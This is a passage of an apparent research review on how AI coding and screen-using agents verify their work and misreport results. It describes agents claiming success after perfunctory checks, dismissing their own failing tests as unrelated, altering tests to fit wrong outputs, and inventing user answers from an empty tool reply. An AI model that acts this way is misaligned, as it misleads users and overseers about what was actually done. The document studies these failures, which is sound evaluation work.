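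Printing the result for 29 February 1900 is a real check if the agent compares it with the calendar, and a record of the run may show whether it did. A sensible agent prints values while investigating and turns the important ones into assertions before it finishes.

### Failures that the agent explains away

Sometimes the agent sees the failure and explains it away. Suppose it runs the seven date tests without any filter and gets "1 failed, 6 passed". The failing test asserts that 29 February 1900 is invalid. The agent decides that the failure predates its change and is unrelated to a complaint about 2024, and reports the bug as fixed.

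The explanation is false, though it is plausible because real projects do contain tests that were already failing. The original parser rejected that date, so the test passed until the agent's edit. The agent could have learned this in seconds by restoring the old code and running that test. Researchers who examined 8,600 real coding sessions saw agents justify skipping tests by claiming that the tests concerned unrelated files or old problems, and the agents seldom confirmed that the problems were old.

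A finite element program only approximates the true answer, so an agent can blame a discrepancy on approximation and move on. In 30 of the 249 wrong submissions (12.0%), Hamdi and colleagues found that the agent had changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, to fit a discrepancy and left the program unchanged. Approximation is often the real cause, which makes the explanation tempting, but the agent can test it by dividing the body into smaller blocks and solving again. An approximation error shrinks, typically to about a quarter when the blocks are half as wide, while the error from a wrong formula levels off.

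Models can also get the facts right but fail to draw the right conclusion. In another of Gao's experiments on interpreting test records, under one of four conditions, a Qwen3 model stated the facts correctly in 40 of 50 answers but gave the right verdict in only 32. In the other eight of those 40, it wrongly declined to give a verdict. So misinterpreting a test record doesn't always make the work look better than it is, although the model was small and the 50 answers include repeated runs of the same tasks.

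Agents have the most room to invent a result when a tool returns an empty one. In one of the 8,600 sessions, an agent was supposed to use a tool to ask the user about design choices, but the tool was broken and the user never saw a question. All sixteen calls returned a line saying that the user had answered, with no answer in it. Each time, the agent made up a specific choice and attributed it to the user, such as keeping both versions of something. It then saved the choices to a file that later agents would treat as settled. The tool's reply looked like a success, much as an empty test run reported as "OK" does, and the agent never mentioned that the answers were missing.

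### Reports that go beyond the evidence

The user usually sees only the agent's closing message. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied these messages in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, using SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between coding agents and developers who had agreed to log their sessions. They chose 500 sessions at random and took one report from each session that had one, which left 435 reports on actual work. One author compared the claims in every report with the conversation and tool records up to that point, and another verified the annotations. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records could support. A missing test was not enough on its own to make a claim unfaithful.

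By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. Yang and colleagues included reports with unresolved claims in the total, so the true share for this sample could be somewhat higher.

To classify agents' unfaithful claims, they used a different set of cases, in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Two authors sorted 339 such claims into eleven types, three of which concern how agents read a check.

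The first is a misreported check result, with 21 claims (6.2%). In one session the agent ran Biome, a tool that looks for errors and formatting problems in web code, and filtered its output to the lines containing "Checked". This left only "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." Later validation found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print that line alongside error messages. The line meant that Biome had changed no files, not that it had found no problems. If the agent had read the full output, it might have seen any errors, and if it had read the remaining line more carefully, it would have known that it needed the rest.

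Another 12 claims (3.5%) rested on evidence from the wrong version of the work. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but its output named an older version of the code. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. This is the same failure as the stale copy of the date parser, except that this agent could have caught it by reading the version identifier in the output it already had.

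In the largest of the three types, with 56 claims (16.5%), the agent offers an intermediate result as proof that something works. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been making OpenCode, a coding agent, hang on startup. It tested the plugin's initialization in isolation, with a mock in place of OpenCode's client, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should "start normally", but when the user tried again, OpenCode still hung. Yang and colleagues concede that "should" expresses some doubt, but the agent also assured the user that startup wouldn't hang, and its test had never used the real services. They suggest that an honest report would have given the result with the mock and said that startup inside OpenCode still had to be checked.

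In a second case of this type, the agent ran no test between making an edit and claiming it worked. A user's program was giving errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create them and said the tables would now exist. After a restart, the same errors appeared. The routine discarded every piece of the database script because each began with a comment, so the new calls ran but created nothing.

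These three types cover at most 89 of the 339 claims, about a quarter. The two biggest types are claims that unfinished work was complete (110) and that the code handled conditions it didn't (71). Some of those claims also came with passing checks. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy. The tests didn't check whether the change had reached the right place. Multiplying the quarter by the 37%, which gives about 9%, is not a sound way to estimate how many reports misread a check, because the 339 claims come from cases in which a user noticed the problem and the agent admitted it, and that favours errors users can easily see.

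Challenging a false claim takes the user some effort. In 286 cases that Yang and colleagues could follow to the end, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded work by the agent, though half the cases took under six minutes. Some of that time went into finishing the task, so the false report didn't cause all of it.

A reader who knows what to compare can apparently catch most unfaithful claims using output the agent already had. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports, the preceding records and a guide to the known types of discrepancy. It flagged 87% of the claims that annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of the claims it flagged were ones they had marked. When asked simply to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found only 60%. The researchers acknowledge that the detector and the annotations may share some errors.

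### Why one study finds 37% and another 2%

The analysis of 8,600 sessions, drawn from SWE-chat and the researchers' own coding traffic, found severe "overselling" in about 1.8% of them. Overselling means the agent's messages would give a reasonable user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports. That sounds much like an unfaithful report, but the rate is only about a twentieth of the rate found for unfaithful reports.

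Differences between users can't explain much of the gap, because both studies draw on SWE-chat. The unit of counting can't explain much of it either. Yang and colleagues looked at one report per session, while the other study judged everything the agent told the user, so the other study should find more if both applied the same standard.

Most of the difference probably comes from the word "severe". A case qualified only if the false claim had serious consequences, such as an untested change going live, or if the conduct was flagrant, as when an agent reads a failing test and then reports success. The instructions excluded honest mistakes, such as misreading a log that looked like a pass, as well as overstatements of real but partial results and cases where the record was unclear. After one model (Claude Opus 5) judged a session severe, a second (GPT-5.6 Sol) made the best case it could for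 the agent and could overturn the verdict. Yang and colleagues had no such threshold, and their unfaithful claims include an agent's statement that a to-do list had 14 items when it had ten.

The Biome report and the 19-millisecond test would almost certainly fall on the mild side of this line. The instructions for the 8,600-session study include a similar case. An agent had added a link to a web page that only signed-in users can see. It requested the page and recognised that it had been redirected to the sign-in screen, but still listed the link under "Verified working", next to features it had tested. The researchers classed this as borderline overselling, not severe, because the user could check the link by looking at the page. A fair comparison with the 37% would need the rate of all overselling, both mild and severe.

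The judges also differed, with people annotating the 435 reports claim by claim and a model reading each of the 8,600 sessions whole. In the larger study, it was hard to catch agents that misled by leaving something out, because this meant checking the entire transcript. The study left out laziness for similar reasons. Some agents could easily have done more to verify a claim, but it was seldom possible to prove neglect.

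The 37% figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to read the evidence behind an agent's report. The 2% figure is closer to the rate at which agents do something a reasonable manager would treat as misconduct. Neither figure measures how often agents check their work perfunctorily, because both come from comparing what the agent claimed with what it had seen, and a report can be accurate even if the check behind it was perfunctory.

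## Perfunctory checks by agents that work through a screen

An agent that works only through screenshots and clicks usually can't write assertions, and it gets nothing like an exit code. To check its work, it has to bring the relevant part of the computer into view, take a screenshot and compare it with what the user asked for, which is closer to printing a value than to asserting one.

A screenshot shows only what is on the screen, so an agent has to look separately for saved files, stored settings and rows further down a list. A check is perfunctory when the agent looks at something that would look the same if the work had failed.

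### A spreadsheet exported with the wrong rows

Suppose a spreadsheet lists 40 orders from January to April, and a user asks the agent to export the 12 orders from March as `march.csv`. The agent filters the sheet to show only the March orders, opens the export dialog, types the file name and clicks "Export". It overlooks a setting for which rows to include, which defaults to all rows, visible or not, so the new file contains all 40 orders.

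What the agent can find out depends on what it does next:

| After clicking "Export", the agent... | Correct file | File with all 40 orders | No file written |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes no new screenshot | sees nothing new | sees nothing new | sees nothing new |
| looks at the spreadsheet window | 12 March orders | 12 March orders | 12 March orders |
| looks for a notice | "Saved march.csv" | "Saved march.csv" | no notice |
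| looks in the folder | `march.csv` is there | `march.csv` is there | `march.csv` is missing |
| opens the file | 12 orders | 40 orders | nothing to open |

Only opening the file distinguishes the correct export from the wrong one. The notice and the folder are still worth checking, because either would reveal that the program had written nothing, but like a file-existence check on the command line, they don't show whether the file's contents are correct. The spreadsheet window is the most misleading place to look, because the filter is still on and the original spreadsheet therefore shows exactly the rows that the exported file should contain.

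Opening the file can also be a perfunctory check. If the list ended in March and ran from newest to oldest, the first screenful of the exported file could contain only March orders. The agent would have to jump to the last row or compare the number of rows with the 12 it expected.

The agent may also rely on its own account of what it did. After clicking, it might write "I have exported the 12 March orders", which describes what it meant to do and would be the same whichever file the program had written. This sentence stays in its prompt, and a few steps later the agent may treat it as a record of what happened.

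### Stopping at the export dialog

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, describe a real run that ended this way. They compared agents that work through the screen with agents that call prepared commands, on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. Both kinds got the same tasks, instructions and starting files, and the same program checked the final state. The screen agents received a screenshot at each step and could only click, drag, type, scroll and use keyboard shortcuts. They were not allowed to open a terminal, so they had to check their files through the screen too.

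In one task, the agent had to add three labels to a recording in Audacity, an audio editor, then save the project and export the labels to a text file. It created all three labels at the right times, used an export dialog, and ended the run with DONE, but the text file did not exist. Looking in the folder would have revealed this failure, but not the wrong rows in the spreadsheet example.

Zhou and colleagues call this a "self-checking and verification gap". The agent completes a plausible series of steps, the interface responds as expected, and the agent stops without confirming that the program wrote the file or stored the setting. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. GPT-5.4, the best screen agent, passed 59.1% of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues read 80 of its failures, chosen at random, and labelled 49 as errors in carrying out a sequence of steps and 31 as failures to find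 the right control. Each failure got one main label, so a run that also lacked a final check was counted under one of these two errors.

That reasonably explains why the Audacity file was missing, since something went wrong in the dialog, but not why the agent reported the task as done. In every false success at a screen, the agent fails to do the task correctly and then fails to catch the problem before it stops. A study that gives each run one label will tend to record only the first failure.

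Zhou and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.4 failed because it didn't know the procedure. For 176 tasks, they rewrote the instructions to include the menu paths, the dialogs to confirm and the steps for saving or exporting. Average time per task fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but the pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one more task. Knowing the steps was evidently not the main difficulty. The example of the rewritten instructions included saving the project but not looking at the saved result afterwards, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether more checking would have helped.

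### 111 false claims in 125 failures

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, counted how many failed runs ended in a claim of success. In their system, ParaGUI, a planner (GPT-5.4) divides a task among up to five workers (Seed-1.8, a ByteDance model). Each worker operates its own desktop for at most 25 steps, shares a folder with the others, and then returns a short written summary and the locations of any files it made. The planner never receives a screenshot.

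The researchers gave ParaGUI 233 tasks, including web searches, online shopping and editing office files. A program then checked the answer or the final state of the files, bookmarks or shopping cart. ParaGUI solved 108 tasks and failed 125. In 14 of the failures, it gave up explicitly or ran out of steps. In the other 111 (89% of the failures), it reported success.

If all 108 successful runs ended in a claim of success, the claim was true in 108 of 219 cases, or 49%. The system solved 46% of its tasks overall, so a claim of success gave the user almost no information about whether the task was done.

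Yu and colleagues read the failed runs and assigned each a main cause. The last column below is an inference from their descriptions of the causes.

| Main cause of the false success | Cases | What would have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| A worker misread, misclicked or searched too literally | 59 | Reading the worker's result correctly |
| The planner divided the task badly | 20 | Comparing the combined result with the whole request |
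| The planner combined correct results wrongly | 13 | Comparing the final answer with the workers' summaries |
| A worker claimed success on an unsolved task | 19 | Looking at the state of the task before claiming success |

Yu and colleagues treat the false claim as a symptom of these causes, and they are right that better checking would not have prevented the original mistakes. But it might have led the system to try again, or at least to report a failure. The 19 cases in the last row are therefore too low a total for bad checking, since all 111 runs ended without anyone catching the mistake. The labels don't show how many of these runs included a weak check and how many had none.

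Looking at the screen again would not have been enough to catch many of the 59 worker errors. A worker that misreads a value on the screen may misread it the same way the second time, just as a test can repeat the mistake in the code it checks. Zooming in might help, because it gives the model a clearer image.

The planner's mistakes are harder for a worker to catch. In some shopping tasks, the planner told each worker to bookmark the cheapest offer in one store, and no agent compared the offers across stores. A worker that opened its bookmark and confirmed the price would have made a substantive check that it had followed its instructions. But that check would provide almost no evidence that the offer was the cheapest overall, which is what the user wanted.

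In another failed run, four workers edited spreadsheets. One of them accidentally moved some cells while trying to select them by dragging, but it noticed the mistake and recovered, so it was evidently watching the screen. All four workers then reported success, the planner answered "Done", and the saved files failed the check. The planner had only the workers' summaries, and nothing in them suggested a problem.

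Seed-1.8 tended to stop too soon even without the planner. Working alone, it failed 168 of the 233 tasks, after an average of 37 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also failed more than half the tasks, but after an average of 80 steps. Yu and colleagues found that when Seed-1.8 stopped early, it had usually given a confident wrong answer rather than given up.

### How the agent's account misleads a judge

A written account of a run can mislead other models too. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-use agents, using 1,019 runs by agents from four model families on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people independently judged whether each run had succeeded, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. About 57% of the runs had failed. Each judge model saw the last five screenshots of a run and the agent's written reasoning and actions at every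 step, then decided whether the run had succeeded.

The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right about 89.7% of the runs. Accepting an unfinished task as complete was every judge's most common mistake and made up two-thirds of all the judges' errors. Overall, judges wrongly accepted failed runs three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones. On 284 especially difficult runs, many of which the human annotators had disagreed about, the best judge's accuracy fell to 69.7%. The judges had been warned that an agent's history might contain false claims of success.

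Several of the failed runs that Sun and colleagues describe contain perfunctory evidence of the kinds in the spreadsheet example:

- **A completed save.** An agent working in Calc, a spreadsheet program, entered a plausible formula and saved the file. The result was zero, although the source data on the screen were not.
- **A successful last step.** An agent working in LibreCAD, a drawing program, got repeated errors while inserting images, then saved the document successfully. The drawing was wrong, but the final save made it look finished.
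- **The agent's own narration.** One task required the agent to run `git status`, a command that lists changed files. The agent's account suggested that it had done so, but the command never appeared in the terminal and neither did any output.

The last case is closer to an invented result than to a perfunctory check. In the Calc case, the evidence of failure was already on the screen, and the agent would have found it by comparing the zero with the data.

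Sun and colleagues varied the judges' input to find out what they relied on. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Showing the judges a different selection of screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point and altered 5–7% of the verdicts. This is no more than chance variation, since 6–9% of verdicts changed when the same judge was asked twice about the same run with some randomness.

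Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's narrative, so a confident closing claim can fool them. The reliance on narrative is well supported. A closing claim could plausibly fool judges, but removing all the text doesn't isolate that effect, because the text also contains useful information, such as what the agent typed, and judges did worse without it. Changing only the closing claim would be a more direct test.

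An agent deciding whether to stop is in a similar position to these judges. In the runs by Yu and colleagues, Seed-1.8 kept only its three most recent screenshots and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept up to ten. Once an earlier screenshot is gone, the agent has to rely on what it wrote about that step. It may trust this account even more than a judge would, because the account also contains the reasoning that led to the mistake. OSReward didn't test agents on their own runs, so this is an inference.

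### Not looking and not judging

An agent can miss a failure because it never looks at the result, or because it looks and doesn't recognise that something is wrong. The best evidence for separating these two causes comes from robot control rather than screen work. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra operated robot arms on 30 tasks, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or building a house from blocks. The agents saw the scene through cameras and decided for themselves when they had finished. A separate program scored the result, and the agents did not see the score.

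Bai and colleagues measured the agents' judgement on simulated runs. Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of its failed runs and Codex in 70.9%. These rates imply that a claim of success raised the chance that the task was done from about 70% to 74% for Claude Code, and from about 72% to 78% for Codex. The claims were only slightly more informative than ParaGUI's.

The researchers then examined the false claims on 23 of the tasks. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without requesting another observation, and Codex made 92.1% that way. The agents usually still had a recent view of the scene, because the system sent the latest pictures from every camera after each reply that moved an arm.

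Bai and colleagues gave those final pictures to a model that had not taken part in the run. This judge recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. These cases must overlap with those in which the agent didn't look again. In at least 40% of Claude Code's false claims and 73% of Codex's, the agent didn't look again and had misjudged pictures in which the judge could see the failure.

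For Codex, the judge used the same model as the agent, so the model could recognise these failures when it was only asked to judge. For Claude Code, part of the difference could come from the judge's model reading images better than the agent's. The percentages also need to be compared with how often the judge rejects successful runs, because a judge that rejected everything would catch every false claim. An agent that has already decided it is finished may have no reason to look at the screen or to judge what it shows, so both failures could have the same cause.

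A fresh judge might do worse on screen work than on a block tower, because a camera shows most of what matters about the tower, but the last few screenshots of a long computer task may not show the result. When Sun and colleagues compared eight judges with the scoring programs of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, agreement fell from 76% to 57% on runs longer than 16 steps.

The two cases call for different checks. In the spreadsheet example, more screenshots of the filtered window would never reveal the extra rows, so the agent has to look somewhere else. In the Calc run, the zero was already in view, so the agent needed to ask what the total should have been instead of taking another screenshot.

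Checking each action separately doesn't solve this problem either. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of whether the robot had grasped or placed an object properly. These agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time. Without the checks, Claude Code failed 16 of 60 runs and claimed success in 14 of those. When the system reported failed grasps and placements, the agent again failed 16 runs and claimed success in 13. When the system also tried to correct the errors, the agent failed 20 and claimed success in 15. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that the checks made the agent more successful.

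An agent that works through a screen can also confirm every step and still fail. In the spreadsheet example, a screenshot after each click would have shown that the filter worked, the dialog opened, the file name was correct and the button responded, but the file would still have contained 40 orders.

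## Which patterns are most frequent

Several studies from 2026 counted how often checks miss mistakes in each of these ways, but their figures are hard to compare because they use different denominators. For example, Wang and colleagues found that when agents finished with one of their own tests failing, they dismissed the failure as old or unrelated 87.5% of the time. These dismissals occurred in only about 12% of all the work the agents handed in, which is the better measure of how common the habit is.

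### Few coding agents skip checking altogether

Luo and colleagues studied ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Language models read each run and marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution. In 99.5% of runs, the agent went on to check that solution.

The largest count comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, in which ten models each worked through 280 chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request started a new conversation on the code left by the previous one, and the agent never learned whether its work had passed the hidden tests. The agents used a test runner such as pytest before 97% of their 55,487 submissions, and no model fell below 90%.

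All 249 wrong programs that Hamdi and colleagues examined came from runs with at least one check. This is less surprising for the harness that accepts work only after a successful run. The other harness, OpenHands, has no such rule, but all 103 of its wrong submissions also came from runs with at least one check.

The lowest rate, 88%, comes from *EGSS* (Mao, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which tested one agent, built on Kimi-K2-Instruct, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In 440 runs, the agent wrote tests, ran them and used the results to improve its patch. This is a stricter criterion than running a test command, so some of the other 60 runs may also have included a check.

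Of the 440 runs, 157 (35.7%) still ended in a wrong patch. Mao and colleagues call this "self-deceptive debugging", in which the agent goes through a verification routine and then accepts a faulty patch. The count is a little broader than that description, because it includes every failed run that checked, whatever the last test showed. The 35.7% is also hard to interpret without a comparison to runs that didn't check. Kimi-K2-Instruct solved 63.2% of the tasks in the paper's baseline. If that figure describes the same runs, the agent solved 283 of 440 tasks with self-checking (64%) and 33 of 60 without it (55%). That gap is small for a group of 60, and the tasks in the two groups may not have been equally hard.

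### What a passing self-test is worth

In FEATUREARC, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, an agent builds one feature in 2 to 10 stages, each extending the agent's code from the previous stage. The benchmark has 73 tasks with 263 stages in total, drawn from 53 projects in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. Ten agents attempted every stage, for a total of 2,630 attempts. Nine ran in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex. After each stage, the researchers ran hidden tests of the new behaviour, but the agent did not see the results and continued from whatever code it had.

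Three language models read the trajectories and labelled how the last test command in each stage had ended. The majority label was final, and the first author chose the label when all three models disagreed. In a blind review, the first author agreed with the majority on 163 of 179 of these labels.

Overall, 73.8% of stages ended with a passing self-test, and 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests. Of all stages, 50.4% passed. The published percentages allow a rough reconstruction of the counts:

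| How the agent's last test ended | Stages that passed the hidden tests | Stages that failed them |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | about 1,023 (77%) | about 918 (70%) |
| Failed | about 166 (13%) | about 201 (15%) |
| No clear result | about 137 (10%) | about 185 (14%) |
| All stages | 1,326 | 1,304 |

Self-tests passed on 77% of correct work and 70% of incorrect work, so a pass was only about 1.1 times as likely when the work was correct. In the earlier example, this ratio was 1.05 for the weak script and 4.75 for the strong one.

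Stronger agents did not have more informative self-tests. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten agents, passed the hidden tests on 68.6% of the stages it ended with a passing self-test and on 68.1% of those it ended with a failing one. Grok 4.7 had the highest ratio between these two rates, at about 1.3. Gemini 3.8 Flash ended 97.3% of its stages with a passing self-test, but about half of those stages failed the hidden tests.

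A passing self-test was weak evidence that a stage was right, even when the previous stage had succeeded. In that case, 71.3% of the stages with a passing self-test were right, compared with 70.2% of all stages that followed a success. Errors carried over from earlier stages therefore can't alone explain why the self-tests were so uninformative, though such errors were common. After a failed stage, only 24.5% of the 713 stages that ended with a passing self-test were right, and in 94.9% of all stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

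Agents may get more passing tests on stages that are easy anyway, so Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task. In the 161 stages where some agents ended on a pass and others on a failure, those that ended on a pass were right 52.9% of the time and those that ended on a failure 47.9%. The gap was wider when they compared what the tests covered. Agents whose checks exercised every acceptance criterion were right 50.4% of the time, while agents that checked only some of the criteria on the same stage were right 38.5% of the time.

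*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports much the same result in its census. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed their hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Since 59% of wrong submissions followed a passing run, as noted earlier, these rates imply that about 61% of correct submissions did too.

Luo and colleagues got a much higher ratio by measuring earlier in the run. They replayed each run up to the agent's first complete solution, graded that solution with the benchmark's official tests, and compared the grade with what the agent's own checks had found. The checks found no error in about 90% of correct solutions and missed the error in roughly 39% of wrong ones.

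| Study | What it counts | Right overall | Right after a passing self-check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | First complete solutions | about 31% | 51.5% | 2.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | Finished stages | 50.4% | 52.7% | 1.1 |
| *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* | Submitted requests | 91.4% | 91.7% | 1.04 |

The 31% is an estimate from the averages Luo and colleagues report. Their 51.5% is almost the same as the 52.7% from FEATUREARC, but it is a large improvement on the starting point, while the 52.7% is almost no improvement.

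The main reason for the difference is probably that agents keep working until their tests pass. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 fixes are right and that the agent tests them all with the same strong script, which passes 95% of right fixes and 20% of wrong ones. The script fails 320 of the 400 wrong fixes, and the agent edits each of these until it passes. Say half of them end up right and the other half are still wrong. If the agent also recognises the 30 false alarms, all 1,000 fixes end with a pass, and 760 are right. The script has raised the success rate from 60% to 76%, but the final pass doesn't help distinguish right fixes from wrong ones, because every fix has one.

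The agents' checks can therefore be useful even when the ratios are near 1. In the study by Luo and colleagues, accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one, and much of that gain presumably came from checking. The ratios near 1 do mean that a final pass is weak evidence of correctness for a user, who usually sees only the end of the run, after the tests have caught the mistakes they can catch.

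### Six weaknesses in 249 wrong programs

The studies above count passes and failures, while Hamdi and colleagues examined what was wrong with the checks. They had six models each attempt 17 finite element programs five times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 1,020 runs. Of these, 677 ended with a correct program, 249 with a wrong one, and 94 without a gradable submission, nearly all because they ran out of tokens.

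The researchers developed the categories by reading more than 20 failed runs and testing drafts on language models. They told the judging models to ignore any weakness that the agent had corrected before submitting. A submission could have several labels.

| Weakness | What the agent did | Wrong submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate test cases | Left out relevant shapes, loads, outputs or state variables | 182 (73.1%) |
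| Generic consistency checks | Took general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, as proof that the numbers were right | 175 (70.3%) |
| Non-independent verification | Used expected values that shared an untested assumption or error with the program | 71 (28.5%) |
| Test accommodation | Changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit a discrepancy | 30 (12.0%) |
| Unverified later edit | Changed the program after testing and submitted it unchecked | 15 (6.0%) |
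| Ineffective assertions | Wrote assertions too loose to catch a meaningful error | 11 (4.4%) |
| No visible verification | Checked nothing | 0 |

The two most common weaknesses often occurred together. Of the 249 submissions, 137 had both and 220 (88%) had at least one. The first is a poor choice of input, such as the aligned cube, and the second is setting too weak a requirement for the result, whatever the input.

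The harness made little difference to how the patterns ranked. Inadequate test cases appeared in 72% of the wrong submissions from the simpler harness and 75% of those from OpenHands, and generic checks appeared in about 70% of each. Only late edits differed much in frequency, with nearly all coming from the simpler harness.

The models differed more:

| Model | Wrong submissions | Inadequate test cases | Generic checks | Non-independent verification | Test accommodation |
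|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 53% | 68% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 62% | 65% | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68 | 87% | 81% | 16% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 37 | 68% | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 | 73% | 58% | 33% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59 | 73% | 78% | 29% | 15% |

Kimi K3 stands out for changing tests to fit its output and for making the same mistake in both program and test. GPT-5.6 Luna mostly tested too little, and it also made 10 of the 15 late edits. These are shares of small groups, so one or two programs more or less would change the figures for Claude Opus 5 a lot.

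The table's percentages are also shares of each model's failures, so they don't show how often each model failed. In 170 runs each, GPT-5.6 Luna submitted a wrong program with inadequate test cases 59 times (35%) and Claude Opus 5 did so 10 times (6%). The table shows 87% and 53%, which makes the two models look much more alike than they are.

### Why samples of failures overstate weak checking

Nobody labelled the checks behind the 677 correct programs, so the 73.1% isn't enough to tell whether inadequate test cases cause failures or are just how these agents normally test. In a hypothetical 1,000 runs, 600 agents never try a distorted mesh and 400 do, and a quarter of the programs in each group have a mistake that appears only on a distorted mesh. The 400 agents find and fix their 100 mistakes, while the other 600 submit their 150. All 150 wrong submissions then have inadequate test cases,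 though only 60% of all the agents tested that way, and so do 450 of the 850 correct submissions.

The labels also benefit from hindsight. The judges in the study by Hamdi and colleagues received the reference program and the benchmark's evaluation results along with the agent's trajectory, so they knew that the program was wrong and on which inputs. If an agent's tests passed and its program then failed on a distorted mesh, the judges could easily see that the agent should have tested one. They might have found the same tests reasonable if the program had been correct. Hindsight doesn't make the labels wrong, since the tests did miss the error, but it means that the 73.1% figure describes what the checks behind wrong programs lacked, not how often agents check inadequately.

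*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* includes a comparison that avoids part of this problem. The researchers randomly sampled 60 wrong and 60 correct submissions from each of five models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2). The runs came from an earlier version of the experiment, in which one conversation continued through a whole chain. They used fixed text-matching rules, not a model, to analyze the agent's commands and their output.

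| What the agent did before submitting | 300 wrong submissions | 300 correct submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the project's own tests | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Wrote a test | 21.7% | 10.0% |
| Saw a test fail at some point | 76.7% | 62.3% |
| Ended on a passing test run | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Ended on a passing run and claimed success | 61.3% | 49.7% |

Among the wrong submissions, 61% ended with a passing test and a claim of success, but half of the correct submissions did too. This ending is therefore not specific to bad runs.

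Running the project's tests was not associated with fewer unnoticed failures. The odds that an agent had run them were 1.44 times as high for wrong submissions as for correct ones (95% interval 0.90 to 2.29). The interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no relationship and don't show that running tests does harm. Agents probably test more when a request is hard, and hard requests fail more often, which could hide a modest benefit from testing.

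The cases the researchers traced suggest why the project's tests help so little. In one chain of requests, for cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs, request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels that a programmer puts above a function to turn it into a command. The argument and option decorators also had to work on their own, and GPT-5.6 implemented this correctly. Request 9 asked for all three to be stackable on one function. In a new conversation, GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve. It saw that the decorators dated from the latest commit and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. It then rewrote the argument and option decorators so that they no longer created a command by themselves.

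All 41 application tests passed, as did the rest of the suite except for two failures that the agent attributed to other causes. The hidden test for request 9 also passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed because the decorators no longer worked alone. The project's own tests didn't cover that behaviour, so they could not have caught the problem. The researchers chose this case for its clarity, not at random.

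Breaking existing behaviour looks like a leading pattern in one study and a minor one in another. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, 38.5% of the first failures in a chain broke only behaviour that had worked before. In FEATUREARC, agents broke existing behaviour elsewhere in only 3.3% of runs where the finished feature worked. The gap shrinks when the units match more closely, since agents in BOBA's chains of 20 requests broke something that had worked in about 2.5% of requests. Starting a new conversation for every request may still make the problem worse, because an agent that remembers writing the decorators is less likely to assume their behaviour doesn't need to be preserved.

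### Failures that agents saw and dismissed

Of the 2,630 stages in FEATUREARC, 367 ended with a failing self-test. In 321 of these, the agent stated that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had checked this by running the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of the 321 cases (7.2%). Hunyuan 4 Preview, a model from Tencent, where most of the researchers work, gave such an explanation for 44 of its 46 failing self-tests and checked it in 5 cases.

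Some of these explanations were surely right. Stages that ended on a failing test still passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time, not far below the average. But the hidden tests for a stage's new behaviour don't show whether the agent damaged something else. Checking whether a failure was already in the starting code doesn't rule out the agent's mistake either, because a later stage's starting code includes the agent's own earlier work, which could have caused the failure.

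Three studies define this pattern differently but find it in similar shares of failed work. In roughly one failure in seven, the agent had evidence that something was wrong. In FEATUREARC, about 201 of the 1,304 failed stages (15%) ended on a failing self-test. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* sampled 300 wrong submissions. In at least 43 of them (14.3%), the agent's own output named a test that later failed in the official grading, and its last mention of that test still reported it as failing. Test accommodation accounts for 12.0% of the wrong finite element programs.

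### Which patterns lead, and for which agents

Among coding agents, the most common weak check is a test that runs the right code but can't expose its mistake, either because the test cases are too easy or because the agent has misunderstood the requirement and tests for the wrong thing. The finite element results suggest this, subject to the reservations above, and FEATUREARC supports it with a different method.

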